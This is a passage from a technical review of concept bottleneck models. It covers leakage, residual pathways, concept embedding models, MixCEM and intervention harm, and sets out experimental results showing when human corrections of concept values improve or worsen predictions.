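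The search stops when accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, when further rounds bring no improvement, or when no suitable candidates remain. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, one round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and a later round added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. The finished model matched or exceeded its teacher on four of six image datasets and came within two points on the other two. On five of the six, it needed 16 to 60 times fewer features than a linear classifier that used the whole dictionary. Choosing features at random used 231 features on average, compared with 145 for the full method, and left a larger gap to the teacher.

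Stammer and colleagues name the features only after the selection, using an automated agent that can generate or edit images to test what each one responds to. They advise having a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen features but not for thousands. Skin lesions were the hardest case. The model needed 135 features to reach 90% of its full accuracy on them, and more than 270 to reach 98%. A dermatologist can check the seven structures in Derm7pt, but could hardly check 270 features for each lesion.

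AnyBottle cannot select a feature that the autoencoder never separated out, even if the teacher uses that information. A weak teacher can also make it miss useful features that are in the dictionary. In one test on sentences from medical abstracts, the teacher was a language model that had not been trained on the task and was only 28% accurate. AnyBottle reached 44% with 23 features, while a linear classifier on the whole dictionary reached 71%.

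A teacher that uses a shortcut passes it on too. If a network recognises waterbirds by the water behind them, using water as a feature reduces disagreement with that network, so the method is likely to select it. Stammer and colleagues respond that a person is more likely to notice the shortcut in a short list of names than in the black box. This is a good argument for naming, provided that someone who knows the subject reads the list.

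Matching a teacher also doesn't show how well corrections would work. The label predictor receives graded activations, which may carry information beyond the name a person later gives them. Stammer and colleagues expect this leakage to be limited because each concept is a single number. They can restrict it further with discrete activations, but the model then usually needs a longer list of concepts to reach the same accuracy.

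### Correcting concepts that no person labelled

Skirzyński and colleagues tested what happens when people correct automatically produced concepts. In the robot experiment described earlier, the twelve concepts an annotator would have noticed left out part of the foot shape, but correcting them still helped. The new comparison kept those twelve concepts and had CLIP label the training images. It also included two lists in which the concepts themselves were produced automatically, one written by a language model and one containing the single words that CLIP ranked highest.

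On all three automated lists, entering the ground-truth labels generally made models less accurate. The effect was starkest on the list with the same twelve names. Correcting every concept raised a concept bottleneck model's accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7% when the training labels were accurate, but lowered it from 71.9% to 53.6% when the labels came from CLIP. Since the names were identical, the difference can be attributed to what the training labels had taught the model to compute under those names.

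To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each concept score with the yes-or-no answer it implied. If the score for pointy hands was 0.7, they entered "yes", as if a person had confirmed it. This doesn't change which concepts count as present, so a model that used only which concepts were present would give the same label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots where they intervened, averaged over three limits on the number of corrections.

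| Concept list | Concept bottleneck model: own answers | Concept bottleneck model: true values | Concept embedding model: own answers | Concept embedding model: true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve concepts, accurate labels | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Same twelve, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 |

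On the automated lists, confirming the model's own predictions did about as much damage as entering the true values. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models relied on leakage, which any intervention erases. The concept embedding model's accuracy over the whole test set fell only slightly, because the procedure intervened on about 5% of its robots.

The test may overstate leakage somewhat, because turning 0.7 into "yes" also discards the model's legitimate doubt about whether the hands are pointy. In the concept bottleneck models on automated lists, "yes" becomes the 95th percentile of the training scores, and several scores that extreme at once may be an unusual input. But the results with accurate labels suggest that these side effects are only part of the explanation. With those labels, the concept embedding model lost 18 points when it received its own answers and gained 9 when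 it received the true ones, so the true values more than made up for what the intervention erased, whereas on the automated lists they made up for little or nothing.

The same thing happened on real images. On Derm7pt, a model trained on clinicians' labels for the seven structures rose from 69.0% to 83.8% when it received all the true values. A model trained on labels from CLIP started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after two corrections and ended at 68.8%. In a single run on photographs of 25 bird species from CUB, correction lowered the accuracy of the model trained on CLIP's labels from 84.8% to 44.5% and raised the other model's from 39.6% to 70.6%, so choosing by uncorrected accuracy would have selected the model that correction made worse.

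Adding names to a list is therefore easy, but making them correctable still takes accurate labels for at least some images. A developer who cannot get many labels can at least run the test with the model's own answers, which requires the true diagnoses but no true concept values. If accuracy falls sharply when a doctor only confirms the model's scores, the scores contain information that the list does not name.

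## The case for letting the model use unnamed information

Espinosa Zarlenga would keep the information that a concept list does not name and train the model so that corrections leave it intact. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are usually incomplete, which makes a strict model less accurate. Naming concepts automatically does not solve this, because it works only for features that people can put into words and that a general-purpose model such as CLIP can recognise, which rules out many specialised tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that few people would accept the lower accuracy, citing user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. If so, developers must either allow some leakage or accept that concept bottleneck models don't suit most real tasks.

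Espinosa Zarlenga answers the objection that leakage spoils the explanation by arguing that a strict model's explanation is partial too. If a diagnosis depends on the number of colours, streaks and dots explain only part of it, whether or not the model uses the colours. A doctor can read and correct the same two scores in either model, so Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to choose the less accurate one.

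The reply leaves out the difference between explaining the diagnosis and explaining the model. The strict model's two scores don't capture everything that makes a lesion a melanoma, but they fully determine the model's output. Anyone with the scores and weights can recompute the probability of 0.41 in the first worked example. If a residual adds 3 to the sum, the scores no longer explain why the probability rose. This may not bother a doctor who mainly wants correct diagnoses, but it will bother one who wants to check how the model reached them.

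Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can encourage shortcuts and can make corrections fail when new images differ from the training images. The paper treats shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

### Benign leakage

The proposal is to allow only benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga's term for leakage that meets two conditions. The definition splits each concept's representation Ĉ_i into a part C̄_i that a correction replaces and a residual part R_i that it leaves unchanged. R is all the residual parts together, and the subscript −i means "every concept except i".

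- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i), for every concept i

The residual is sufficient if, given the true concept values, it is as informative about the label as the whole image. In the lesion example, the residual would have to contain whatever the image shows about colours and any other unnamed factor.

Localisation means that the replaceable part of a concept must add as much information about the label as the true concept does. Among the 1,000 invented lesions, learning about the streaks removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis for someone who already knows about the dots. The streak score should remove about as much for a label predictor that already has the dot score and the residual. If the residual already determined the diagnosis, the streak score would add nothing and correcting it would be pointless.

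The definition works badly when a concept matters only in combination with an unnamed factor. Suppose the label is the XOR of one named concept and one unnamed factor, each present half the time. The natural residual is the unnamed factor. The concept alone gives no information about the label, while the concept and that residual together determine it, so the two sides of the localisation condition are 0 bits and 1 bit. A residual that contains the label satisfies both conditions exactly, although it makes the concept useless.

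Espinosa Zarlenga does not present the conditions as a guarantee. They describe the representation, and a label predictor can still fail to use the concept scores in it. Verghese and colleagues prove that true corrections can make predictions worse even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds.

### Concept embedding models

One way to keep unnamed information through a correction is to give each concept more than one number. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two lists of numbers, called embeddings, for each concept: ĉ_i⁺ for when it is present and ĉ_i⁻ for when it is absent. The model also estimates the probability p̂_i that the concept is present, and the label predictor receives the mixture

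ĉ_i = p̂_i ĉ_i⁺ + (1 − p̂_i) ĉ_i⁻.

Suppose the model gives irregular streaks a probability of 0.1, but a dermatologist sees them. Setting p̂_i to 1 replaces the mixture with ĉ_i⁺ alone. Both embeddings depend on the image, so ĉ_i⁺ can differ between lesions with many colours and lesions with one. In an ordinary soft model, the correction would overwrite that difference.

In one task from the 2022 experiments, eight facial attributes in CelebA defined 256 classes, but the models were given only six of the attributes as concepts, so each combination of concept values fit four classes. The concept embedding model was 30.6% accurate, compared with 24.2% for a hard-concept model and 26.8% for a black-box network. A hybrid model, which has a separate block of unnamed units next to its concept scores, reached 30.2%, but correcting its concepts hardly changed its predictions.

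The concept embedding model was also more robust than ordinary concept bottleneck models when a few of the supplied concept values were wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the embedding for the wrong value still contains useful information about the label. That protects against a doctor's mistakes, but it also makes the label depend on more than the value the doctor enters. Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept embedding models may be less interpretable than ordinary concept bottleneck models, because their richer representations tend to amplify leakage.

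### Random interventions during training

Part of the model's responsiveness comes from a training method called RandInt. At each training step, RandInt gives each concept an independent 25% chance of having its predicted probability replaced with the true value. The label predictor therefore learns from partly corrected inputs. When RandInt supplies a true value, only the matching one of the concept's two embeddings reaches the label predictor, so an error in the predicted label adjusts only that embedding.

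On CUB, higher intervention rates slightly lowered accuracy without corrections, and the benefit for corrections levelled off at a rate of around 25%. But the method made corrections less effective in ordinary concept bottleneck models with incomplete concept sets. The 2022 paper's explanation is that the random changes train the label predictor to rely less on any single concept, while the model has no spare embedding to adjust.

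Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, identify two weaknesses in RandInt. A wrong label costs the same after one correction as after twenty, so training does not specifically reward doing better with more help. RandInt also chooses concepts at random, whereas a person would start with the most useful ones. Their version measures the label loss before and after a series of T corrections and combines the two as

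(loss before + γ^T · loss after) / (1 + γ^T).

If γ is 1.1, for example, the loss after ten corrections counts 2.6 times as much as the loss before them. Another part of the model learns to select the next concept to correct. It imitates a procedure that has access to the true label and always picks the correction that most increases that label's probability.

### A loss for fully corrected concepts

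Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 proposal is simpler and works with any architecture. It adds one term to the usual training loss:

L_int = E[ L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ].

Here g(x | C := c) is the representation of image x with every concept set to its true value. The term, weighted by λ_int, penalises wrong labels predicted from this representation. Computing it takes one extra pass through the label predictor, which lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by about 10%. As λ_int grows, training approaches independent training, in which the label predictor learns only from true concept values.

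The link to sufficiency follows from an identity. If corrections leave the residual intact and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest achievable value of the loss is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training cannot change H(Y | C), so minimising the loss maximises I(Y; R | C), the left side of the sufficiency condition. The label predictors in the experiments were single linear layers, so they may not be as flexible as this argument assumes.

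Espinosa Zarlenga describes random interventions (RandInt) as an approximation to this loss, but the approximation is loose. With 22 concepts and a 25% chance of correcting each, a typical training step corrects five or six and almost never all 22. Both methods reward correct labels after true values have replaced predicted ones, but hybrid models trained with L_int became highly responsive to corrections, while those trained with RandInt did not.

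The identity doesn't explain why corrections should stay effective, because a residual that contains the model's best guess at the label can also achieve high sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that they stay effective because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution that fits. When the true streak value is always available in a known place, the simplest solution is to read it there and use the residual for the rest, since copying the streaks into the residual as well would take extra work.

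An experiment on CUB with 22 concepts supports this idea. Espinosa Zarlenga took a black-box network, assigned one internal unit to each concept, and trained it with L_int but without any loss for predicting concepts. The network began to respond to corrections, and the assigned units predicted their concepts with a mean AUC of 0.81.

Another likely reason is that the 22 true concept values, which alone allow 84.9% accuracy on CUB, contain information the network cannot get from the photograph. A label predictor that ignored these values would therefore have a high L_int. The incentive to use them should be weaker when the image is more informative than the concepts, as with the nine concepts of AwA2.

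The loss can't preserve unnamed information that has no separate place in the model. On AwA2 with nine concepts, it made jointly trained soft models more accurate than the strict model before correction. Their accuracy fell when corrections began, because each correction overwrote a score that contained unnamed information. A large residual can also memorise a small training set. To prevent this on SUN, which has 717 types of scene and about 20 images of each, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off 75% of the residual units at random during training.

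### A test with 500 unnamed units

The main test uses CUB with 22 concepts. The leaky model is a hybrid that adds 500 unnamed units to the concept scores and is trained with L_int. The strict model is an independently trained concept bottleneck model.

| Measure | Strict model | Hybrid with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy before correction | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Mean concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |
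| Shared with the strict model's five largest weights | 4.45 (a second strict model) | 4.31 |

After several corrections, the hybrid was also more accurate than the strict model was with every concept corrected. The strict model was trained independently, so its label predictor was never trained on mistaken concepts, but this probably accounts for little of the gap in starting accuracy. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, a jointly trained model without a residual was only 49.0% accurate on the same 22 concepts.

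For the last row, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in both label predictors and counted how many appeared on both lists. The average was 4.31, almost as many as two strict models with different random starting points shared. For a hybrid trained without L_int, it was only 2.01. Two random lists of five from the 22 named concepts would share about 1.1, so large weights on named concepts don't fully explain the high overlap. The result also held for lists of other lengths.

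The hybrid's label predictor gives its largest weights to nearly the same concepts as a strict model's. This overlap is good evidence that L_int changes how the model uses concepts. It is much weaker evidence that the hybrid reaches its answers the way a strict model does, which is the conclusion Espinosa Zarlenga draws from it.

An input's influence depends on its range as well as its weight. The concept scores lie between 0 and 1, but the unnamed units have no limits. A concept with a weight of 3 can change the sum by at most 3, while an unnamed unit with a weight of 0.5 can change it by 10 if its value varies by 20. Many small weights can also add up. If each of the 500 unnamed units had a weight of 0.05 and a value of 1, together they would add 25 to the sum, and none would appear among the top five.

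The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed units do matter this much. The two models predict the concepts about equally well, so most of the hybrid's 26-point advantage must come through the residual. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still carry a lot of label information in its residual. They also found that directly penalising dependence on the residual reduced it more effectively than two methods for making models use their concepts more.

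Espinosa Zarlenga challenges critics to give a measurable sense in which a leaky model is less interpretable, and argues that their claim is otherwise unfalsifiable. The Sidechannel Independence Score is one such measure. It is the share of predictions that stay the same when the residual no longer depends on the image. Espinosa Zarlenga does not report it for the hybrid. A low score would mean that many of the species predictions depend on the residual, even if the largest weights are similar.

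### Updating the residual after a correction

In the hybrid model, the residual stays the same when someone corrects a concept, even though a correction is often evidence about other features. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who corrects a yellow warbler's main colour to yellow. The correction makes a yellow crown more likely, but an ordinary concept bottleneck model leaves the crown score unchanged. Their model predicts a mean score for each concept and a covariance matrix, which describes how the scores vary together. Correcting one concept therefore shifts the scores of related ones.

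*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* extends this to unnamed variables. The model treats the concept scores z_c and the residual scores z_r as parts of one multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. Their means are μ_c and μ_r, and the covariance matrix has blocks Σ_cc, Σ_rr, Σ_rc and Σ_cr for variation within and between the two parts. When a person corrects every concept, giving the scores z_c*, the residual scores follow a new distribution:

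z_r | z_c* ~ N( μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c* − μ_c), Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr ).

The new mean is the old mean plus a shift that depends on how far the corrections moved the concept scores and how strongly the residual scores vary with them. The second expression is the remaining uncertainty, which is never greater than before.

Suppose a model has one concept, irregular streaks, and one residual variable that tends to be high for lesions with many colours. The streak score has a mean of −2 and a variance of 2, the residual score has a mean of −1, and their covariance is 1. Correcting the streak score to 2 raises it by 4, so the residual mean rises by 4 × 1/2 = 2, from −1 to 1. This raises the corresponding probability from 0.27 to 0.73. The model now treats the lesion as more likely to have many colours, even though nobody has rechecked them.

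For this to help, the residual has to be related to the concepts without merely repeating them. But Zabounidis and colleagues train the residual to be independent of the concepts, so the Gaussian update would change almost nothing.

The table shows accuracy before any correction. All the residual models in it have 20 residual variables.

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
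| Hard concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic, no residual | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic, without L_int | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic, with L_int | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Black-box | 64.8% | 92.5% |

The models that can use unnamed information match or come close to the black-box network's accuracy, while the strict models are far less accurate. With every concept corrected, the residual stochastic model trained with L_int exceeds 90% accuracy on CUB. The concept embedding model does slightly better at that point, but the residual stochastic model is more accurate after only a few corrections, which is the more likely situation in practice.

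With 500 residual variables instead of 20, the model needed the special loss, L_int, to benefit much from corrected concepts. Without L_int, the larger model's label accuracy on CUB stayed almost flat as more concepts received their true values, whereas with it, accuracy rose about as steeply as the smaller model's. Concept accuracy followed a similar course in all these models, so label accuracy stayed flat because the label predictor hardly used the corrected concepts. A user who looked only at the concept scores would not notice this difference.

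The benefit of the Gaussian update is less clear. Both versions of the model use it, so comparing them shows the effect of L_int but not of the update. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid also became highly responsive to corrections with L_int, even though its residual stays fixed, which suggests that the loss accounts for most of the responsiveness. The update can also have little effect, because the covariance matrix describes how scores vary together for a single image. Two scores can rise and fall together across images while having almost no covariance within any one of them. In that case, correcting the streaks would barely move the residual, even if streaked lesions usually have more colours.

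## Whether a residual pathway makes errors with unnamed causes correctable

A residual pathway makes a model with a short concept list more accurate, but the two responses to incomplete concept sets differ on whether a person can correct the errors that unnamed factors still cause.

### No concept left to change

Verghese and colleagues write the label predictor of such a model as f(c, z), where c holds the named concepts and z is the residual. The training data contain only images, named concepts and labels, so any z that helps predict the label can lower the training loss, and no part of z has to correspond to a particular unnamed factor. A correction changes c but not z. Once every named concept has its true value, any remaining error comes from z, f or noise in the label, and no further concept correction is possible.

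Adding a residual z to the earlier melanoma formula gives σ(−2 + 2.5s + 2d + z). Suppose z is 3 when the network detects many colours and 0 otherwise. None of the lesions below has irregular streaks or dots, so the scores s = 0 and d = 0 are correct for all of them.

| Lesion | z | Probability of melanoma | With residual | Without residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with many colours | 3 | 0.73 | Right | Wrong |
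| Melanoma with many colours, faded by poor lighting | 0 | 0.12 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Benign lesion with one colour and a coloured reflection | 3 | 0.73 | Wrong | Right |

The residual prevents an error on the well-lit melanoma. On the faded melanoma, a dermatologist who checks both scores finds nothing to correct. The benign lesion is a worse case because the residual caused the error and both scores are already at their lowest values. The dermatologist cannot force the right diagnosis even by entering a false score, because no score would bring the probability below one half.

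The model in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* is a partial exception, since correcting a concept also shifts its residual. But the shift follows the usual relationship between the two. If streaked lesions usually have many colours, correcting the streaks moves the residual towards "many colours", which is the wrong direction for a streaked lesion with only one colour. When the concept scores are already right, as in the table, correcting them barely shifts the residual. The model also lets a person set a residual variable directly, but these variables have no names, so nobody would know what value to enter.

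### Robots with unfamiliar feet

The robot task of Skirzyński and colleagues is a good test of this argument because they wrote the labelling rule and know which concept is missing. The rule adds 6 points for each of five features (a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears) and 8 for pointy feet. It subtracts 3 for knees, 2 for elbows and 16.5 for every robot regardless of its features. Robots with a positive total are nearly always one type, and those with a negative total are nearly always the other. Only 8% have totals so close to zero that chance noticeably affects their type.

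As before, one version of the task has seven concepts, including pointy feet. The other has twelve, because it replaces pointy feet with the six foot shapes from the training pictures. 40% of the test robots have foot shapes that match none of the six, although half of those robots have pointy feet.

The seven-concept list, used earlier as the complete list, also omits the elbows. This omission accounts for most of the errors that remained after all seven concepts were corrected.

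We can calculate the correction ceilings from the rule if we assume that each body part is present in half the robots, independently of the others. If a robot has at most one or at least four of the five 6-point features, its type is practically certain regardless of its feet. This is true of 37.5% of robots. For the rest, the best guess without knowing the feet is right 63.9% of the time. The ceiling for robots with new feet is therefore 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.639 = 77%. The ceiling is 93% for robots whose feet the list covers and 87% for the whole test set.

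The plain model's results on the two groups, 77% and 92%, almost match these ceilings, so a better label predictor could hardly have helped.

A residual could in principle do better, because the feet are visible in the pictures. A model that combined the corrected concepts with the foot shape in the image could reach 93% on all the robots. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three architectures that use information beyond the listed concepts: the concept embedding and energy-based models described earlier, and a probabilistic model that represents each concept by a distribution over embeddings instead of a single score.

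| Architecture | Twelve concepts, uncorrected | Twelve concepts, corrected | Seven concepts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 77.6% | 85.7% | 92.0% |
| Concept embedding | 85.8% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| Probabilistic | 86.1% | 86.1% | 90.2% |
| Energy-based | 74.0% | 84.3% | 91.0% |

Before correction, the concept embedding and probabilistic models were about eight points more accurate than the plain model on the incomplete list, as supporters of a residual would expect. After correction, their lead shrank to two points for the concept embedding model and less than half a point for the probabilistic one. None of the four models outperformed the 88%-accurate black-box network until the list included pointy feet.

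"Corrected" has a slightly weaker meaning here than in most experiments. The procedure supplied all the true values, but only for robots where corrections had more than a 20% chance of changing the label, according to the model's concept probabilities.

### Why the richer models failed

Skirzyński and colleagues traced each architecture's failure to a different cause. To test whether the concept embedding model's embeddings contained the missing foot shape, they trained a probe to tell pointy feet from flat ones using each robot's six foot embeddings. The probe was at least 99% accurate in all four runs when they trained and tested it on separate groups of robots with new feet. When they trained it on the original training robots but still tested it on robots with new feet, its accuracy was 90%, 58%, 48% and 30%.

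The embeddings therefore contained the information, but a classifier trained on familiar feet could not reliably extract it. The label predictor, also trained on familiar feet, had the same problem. On familiar feet, the difference between pointy and flat changed its score for the robot's type by 8 to 13 units. On new feet, the change was below 2 in three of the four runs and 7.7 in the other, the one where the second probe reached 90%.

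Accuracy before correction followed the same pattern, at 83% on the robots with new feet in that run and 71% to 74% in the others. A model that ignored the feet could reach 77% under the rule by using only the five 6-point features. In most runs, then, the residual gave no visible benefit on these robots and may have lowered the label predictor's accuracy.

The sufficiency condition for benign leakage would not have caught this problem, because the embeddings contained the foot shape almost perfectly.

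The probabilistic model failed because of how it handles corrections. A correction replaces a concept's image-based embedding with a fixed vector for "present" or "absent", which training matches to the concept predictor's output. If the predictor cannot recognise a concept, the two vectors are nearly identical. Entering the true value then discards the embedding's information about the image and adds almost no information about the concept.

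The energy-based model uses the same encoding of the image to detect concepts and to predict the label before any correction. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the concept terms in its loss, its uncorrected accuracy rose by about eight points. The gain averaged 11 points on robots with new feet and six on the others. They conclude that learning an incomplete set of concepts made the encoding less informative about the label.

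That explains the energy-based model's poor start better than its result after correction. Once a person intervenes, this model predicts the label from the concept values alone, so the correction ceiling applies to it again. The same is true of the probabilistic model once every embedding is a fixed vector. Only the concept embedding model keeps image information through a full correction, so it is the only one here that tests f(c, z). Its corrected accuracy was 87.6%, less than a point above the 87% ceiling, although using the foot shape well could have added six points.

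The exact figures call for caution because the pictures were only 32 pixels wide and the networks were small. A larger network trained on more varied feet might have learned a general notion of pointiness.

Naming a missing factor makes new cases correctable only if the name is general enough to cover them. With "pointy feet" on the seven-concept list, the fully corrected plain model got 91% of the robots with new feet right, because a person can recognise an unfamiliar foot as pointy even when the network cannot. Naming the six specific shapes did not help with new feet.

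### How a residual can spoil corrections

The new feet changed only the unnamed factor. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added noise to the images instead. They trained models on ordinary photographs, then speckled the test images by changing up to 10% of the colour values to the maximum or minimum. The simulated corrections still supplied the true concept values, much as a doctor might recognise bone spurs on a noisy X-ray.

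In a plain concept bottleneck model, each correction replaces a score with a constant. Once every concept has its true value, the label predictor receives the same input for a noisy photograph as for a clean one. In a concept embedding model, a correction only chooses between the embeddings for "present" and "absent", and the network computes both from the noisy image. The label predictor then receives embeddings unlike any it was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the label predictor's inputs in two dimensions and found that clean and noisy images formed separate clusters even after full correction. They call the resulting loss of accuracy "leakage poisoning".

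The table shows accuracy with every concept corrected. The bird and animal tasks use the shortened lists of 22 and nine concepts, respectively, and the face task is the earlier CelebA task, with six of the eight attributes that define the label. The intervention-aware model comes from *Learning to Receive Help*, and MixCEM is the remedy Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose.

| Model | Birds, clean | Birds, noisy | Animals, clean | Animals, noisy | Faces, clean | Faces, noisy |
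|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on true concepts | 87.6% | 87.6% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Plain concept bottleneck | 79.6% | 79.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Hybrid | 87.5% | 24.3% | 92.4% | 28.6% | 36.4% | 10.9% |
| Concept embedding | 92.1% | 44.6% | 96.7% | 35.5% | 54.8% | 11.8% |
| Intervention-aware embedding | 96.1% | 78.0% | 96.8% | 42.1% | 68.8% | 33.2% |
| MixCEM | 96.6% | 90.4% | 98.5% | 83.7% | 69.2% | 62.5% |

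Before correction, every model in the table had an accuracy between 5% and 20% on noisy bird and animal images. Corrections recovered more of the lost accuracy in some models than in others. On clean bird photographs, the fully corrected concept embedding model was 12 points more accurate than the plain model, but on noisy ones it was 35 points less accurate.

The damage also occurs when the concept list is complete. With all 85 animal concepts, the true values determine the species, and the plain model reached 99.5% accuracy on both clean and noisy images. The concept embedding model reached 98.9% on clean images but only 44.8% on noisy ones, where a residual that the task did not need made more than half of its predictions wrong.

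The severity varies with the design and the task. A post-hoc model with a residual still reached 76.0% on noisy animal images, close to what the concepts alone allow, but the same design reached only 18.4% on noisy bird photographs.

Espinosa Zarlenga later defends leakage and sets such safety concerns aside, arguing that they are not specific to concept-based models. Noise does harm any network's uncorrected predictions, but the failure after full correction does not occur in the plain model.

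### A residual that fades when the model is unsure

MixCEM limits the residual's influence on images that look unfamiliar. For each concept it learns two fixed embeddings, c̄_i⁺ for "present" and c̄_i⁻ for "absent", which are the same for every image. It then adds a residual r_i computed from the image x:

c_i^± = c̄_i^± + (1 − H(p̂_i)) · r_i^±(x).

p̂_i is the predicted probability that concept i is present, and H is its entropy in bits, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the probability is 0.5. The model uses 92% of the residual at a probability of 0.99, 12% at 0.7, and none at 0.5. Noisy images tend to make concept predictions less certain, which shrinks the residual and leaves mainly the fixed embeddings. After training, a calibration step adjusts the probabilities to better reflect the model's real uncertainty.

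Training adds a loss, L(y, f(c̄)), that penalizes wrong labels predicted from only the true concept values and the fixed embeddings. L_int, the loss from the previous section, also uses the true concept values but keeps the residual. Removing the residual forces the label predictor to learn to predict labels without it. Training also switches off residuals at random.

In tests on bird images with a quarter of the training data, giving the extra loss too little weight made corrected predictions worse on both clean and noisy images. Changing how often training switched off the residuals made little difference, unless it switched them off every time. This suggests that learning to predict from the named concepts alone accounts for much of the improvement.

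Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. A model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier given only the true values of the corrected concepts, whichever concepts a person corrects and whatever the test images. MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images. It fell short briefly on the faces and also on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy after full correction was 88.9%, against 91.3% for the concept-only classifier. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute both shortfalls to unreliable concept labels.

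On noisy animal images, MixCEM's 83.7% accuracy is well above the 76% possible from true concept values alone, so its residual still contributed useful information. The evidence from the bird images is weaker because the small neural network used to estimate the maximum accuracy from concepts may have underestimated it by a few points, which could explain MixCEM's three-point lead.

MixCEM also did better than the concept embedding model on blurred, rotated and shrunken images. In another test, each example contained eleven handwritten digits, and the label was whether their sum exceeded a quarter of the maximum. Only five of the digits were named concepts. At test time, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced the handwriting with photographs of house numbers. With the five named digits corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than the concept embedding model's, but only three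 points higher than the probabilistic model's. Correcting all five removes the probabilistic model's image information, so most of MixCEM's advantage over the concept embedding model in this test probably came from suppressing the residual rather than from using information about the six unnamed digits.

MixCEM's main weakness is that it measures uncertainty about the named concepts, not about the unnamed factor. A sharp photograph of a lesion without streaks or dots could produce confident concept scores even if its colours were unlike anything in the training data. The residual would then pass through at nearly full strength, and MixCEM gives a person no new way to correct it when it is wrong. The robots with new feet could pose the same problem, but Skirzyński and colleagues did not test MixCEM on them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that corrections cannot help when an image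 is so degraded that an expert cannot recognise the concepts.

### When the extra information helps

Several of these models are still more accurate on clean images than the true concepts alone allow, as the residual stochastic model is on birds with 22 concepts. They can do this because the clean test images resemble the training images. Wing colour is not on the shortened bird list, but the training photographs show the wings of all 200 species, so the residual can learn which colours go with which species. The new robot feet, by contrast, were outside the range of the training data. The noisy photographs still showed familiar wings, but the noise changed how the network encoded them. In both cases, the label predictor received residual values that it had not learned to use.

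Because the two unnamed factors in the face task are known, the task shows which errors remain even under good conditions. With all six named attributes corrected, MixCEM was right on 69% of clean images, 14 points more than the classifier on true concepts. If the label predictor used the six corrected attributes properly, the remaining 31% of predictions must have been wrong about at least one of the two unnamed factors. A person might easily see the mistake in the photograph but could not correct it through the six concepts.

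On current evidence, a residual pathway reduces errors from unnamed factors where the training data covered those factors, and can add errors elsewhere. It does not make the remaining errors correctable, because a person can correct them only if the factor has a name, or at least a control that the person knows how to set.

A single accuracy figure after full correction cannot show how far this holds. A better experiment would use a task with a known rule and sort the errors that remain after full correction into two groups. In the first group, the named concepts are enough to determine the label, so the error must come from the label predictor or the residual. In the second, the label also depends on an unnamed factor. The experiment would count the errors in each group for a plain model, a concept embedding model and MixCEM, first on data like the training data and then on shifted data.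 It should change the unnamed factor and the image quality separately, since the two changes may affect the residual differently.

The robot generator already controls both foot shape and image resolution, so the experiment would need little new material. Skirzyński and colleagues report accuracy by foot shape for the plain model after full correction and for the concept embedding model before correction. If a residual reduced the second group of errors even on robots with new feet, the case for it would be much stronger. If it helped only with familiar feet, developers would need to know how well their training data covered factors they had not named.

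## When a true correction makes the prediction worse

When the dermatologist replaces a false concept value with the true one, the model's diagnosis can change from right to wrong. True values made predictions worse in one of the joint knee models and in several models that Skirzyński and colleagues trained on labels from CLIP. The choice between strict and leaky models depends partly on whether missing concepts only limit how much corrections can help or also contribute to corrections making predictions worse.

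### Harm after some corrections and after all of them

Verghese and colleagues call this effect intervention harm. For a set S of corrected concepts, they define it as

η(S) = loss(S) − loss(∅).

Here loss(S) is the average prediction loss when the concepts in S have their true values, the other concepts keep their predicted values, and any residual stays the same. The second term is the loss with no corrections. A positive η(S) means the corrections did harm on average. Full harm is the value of η(S) when S contains every named concept, and partial harm is its value when S contains only some of them.

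For a diagnosis, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct diagnosis. A drop in that probability from 0.73 to 0.27 raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31. The loss can also rise when the model's diagnosis stays the same, for instance when the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85.

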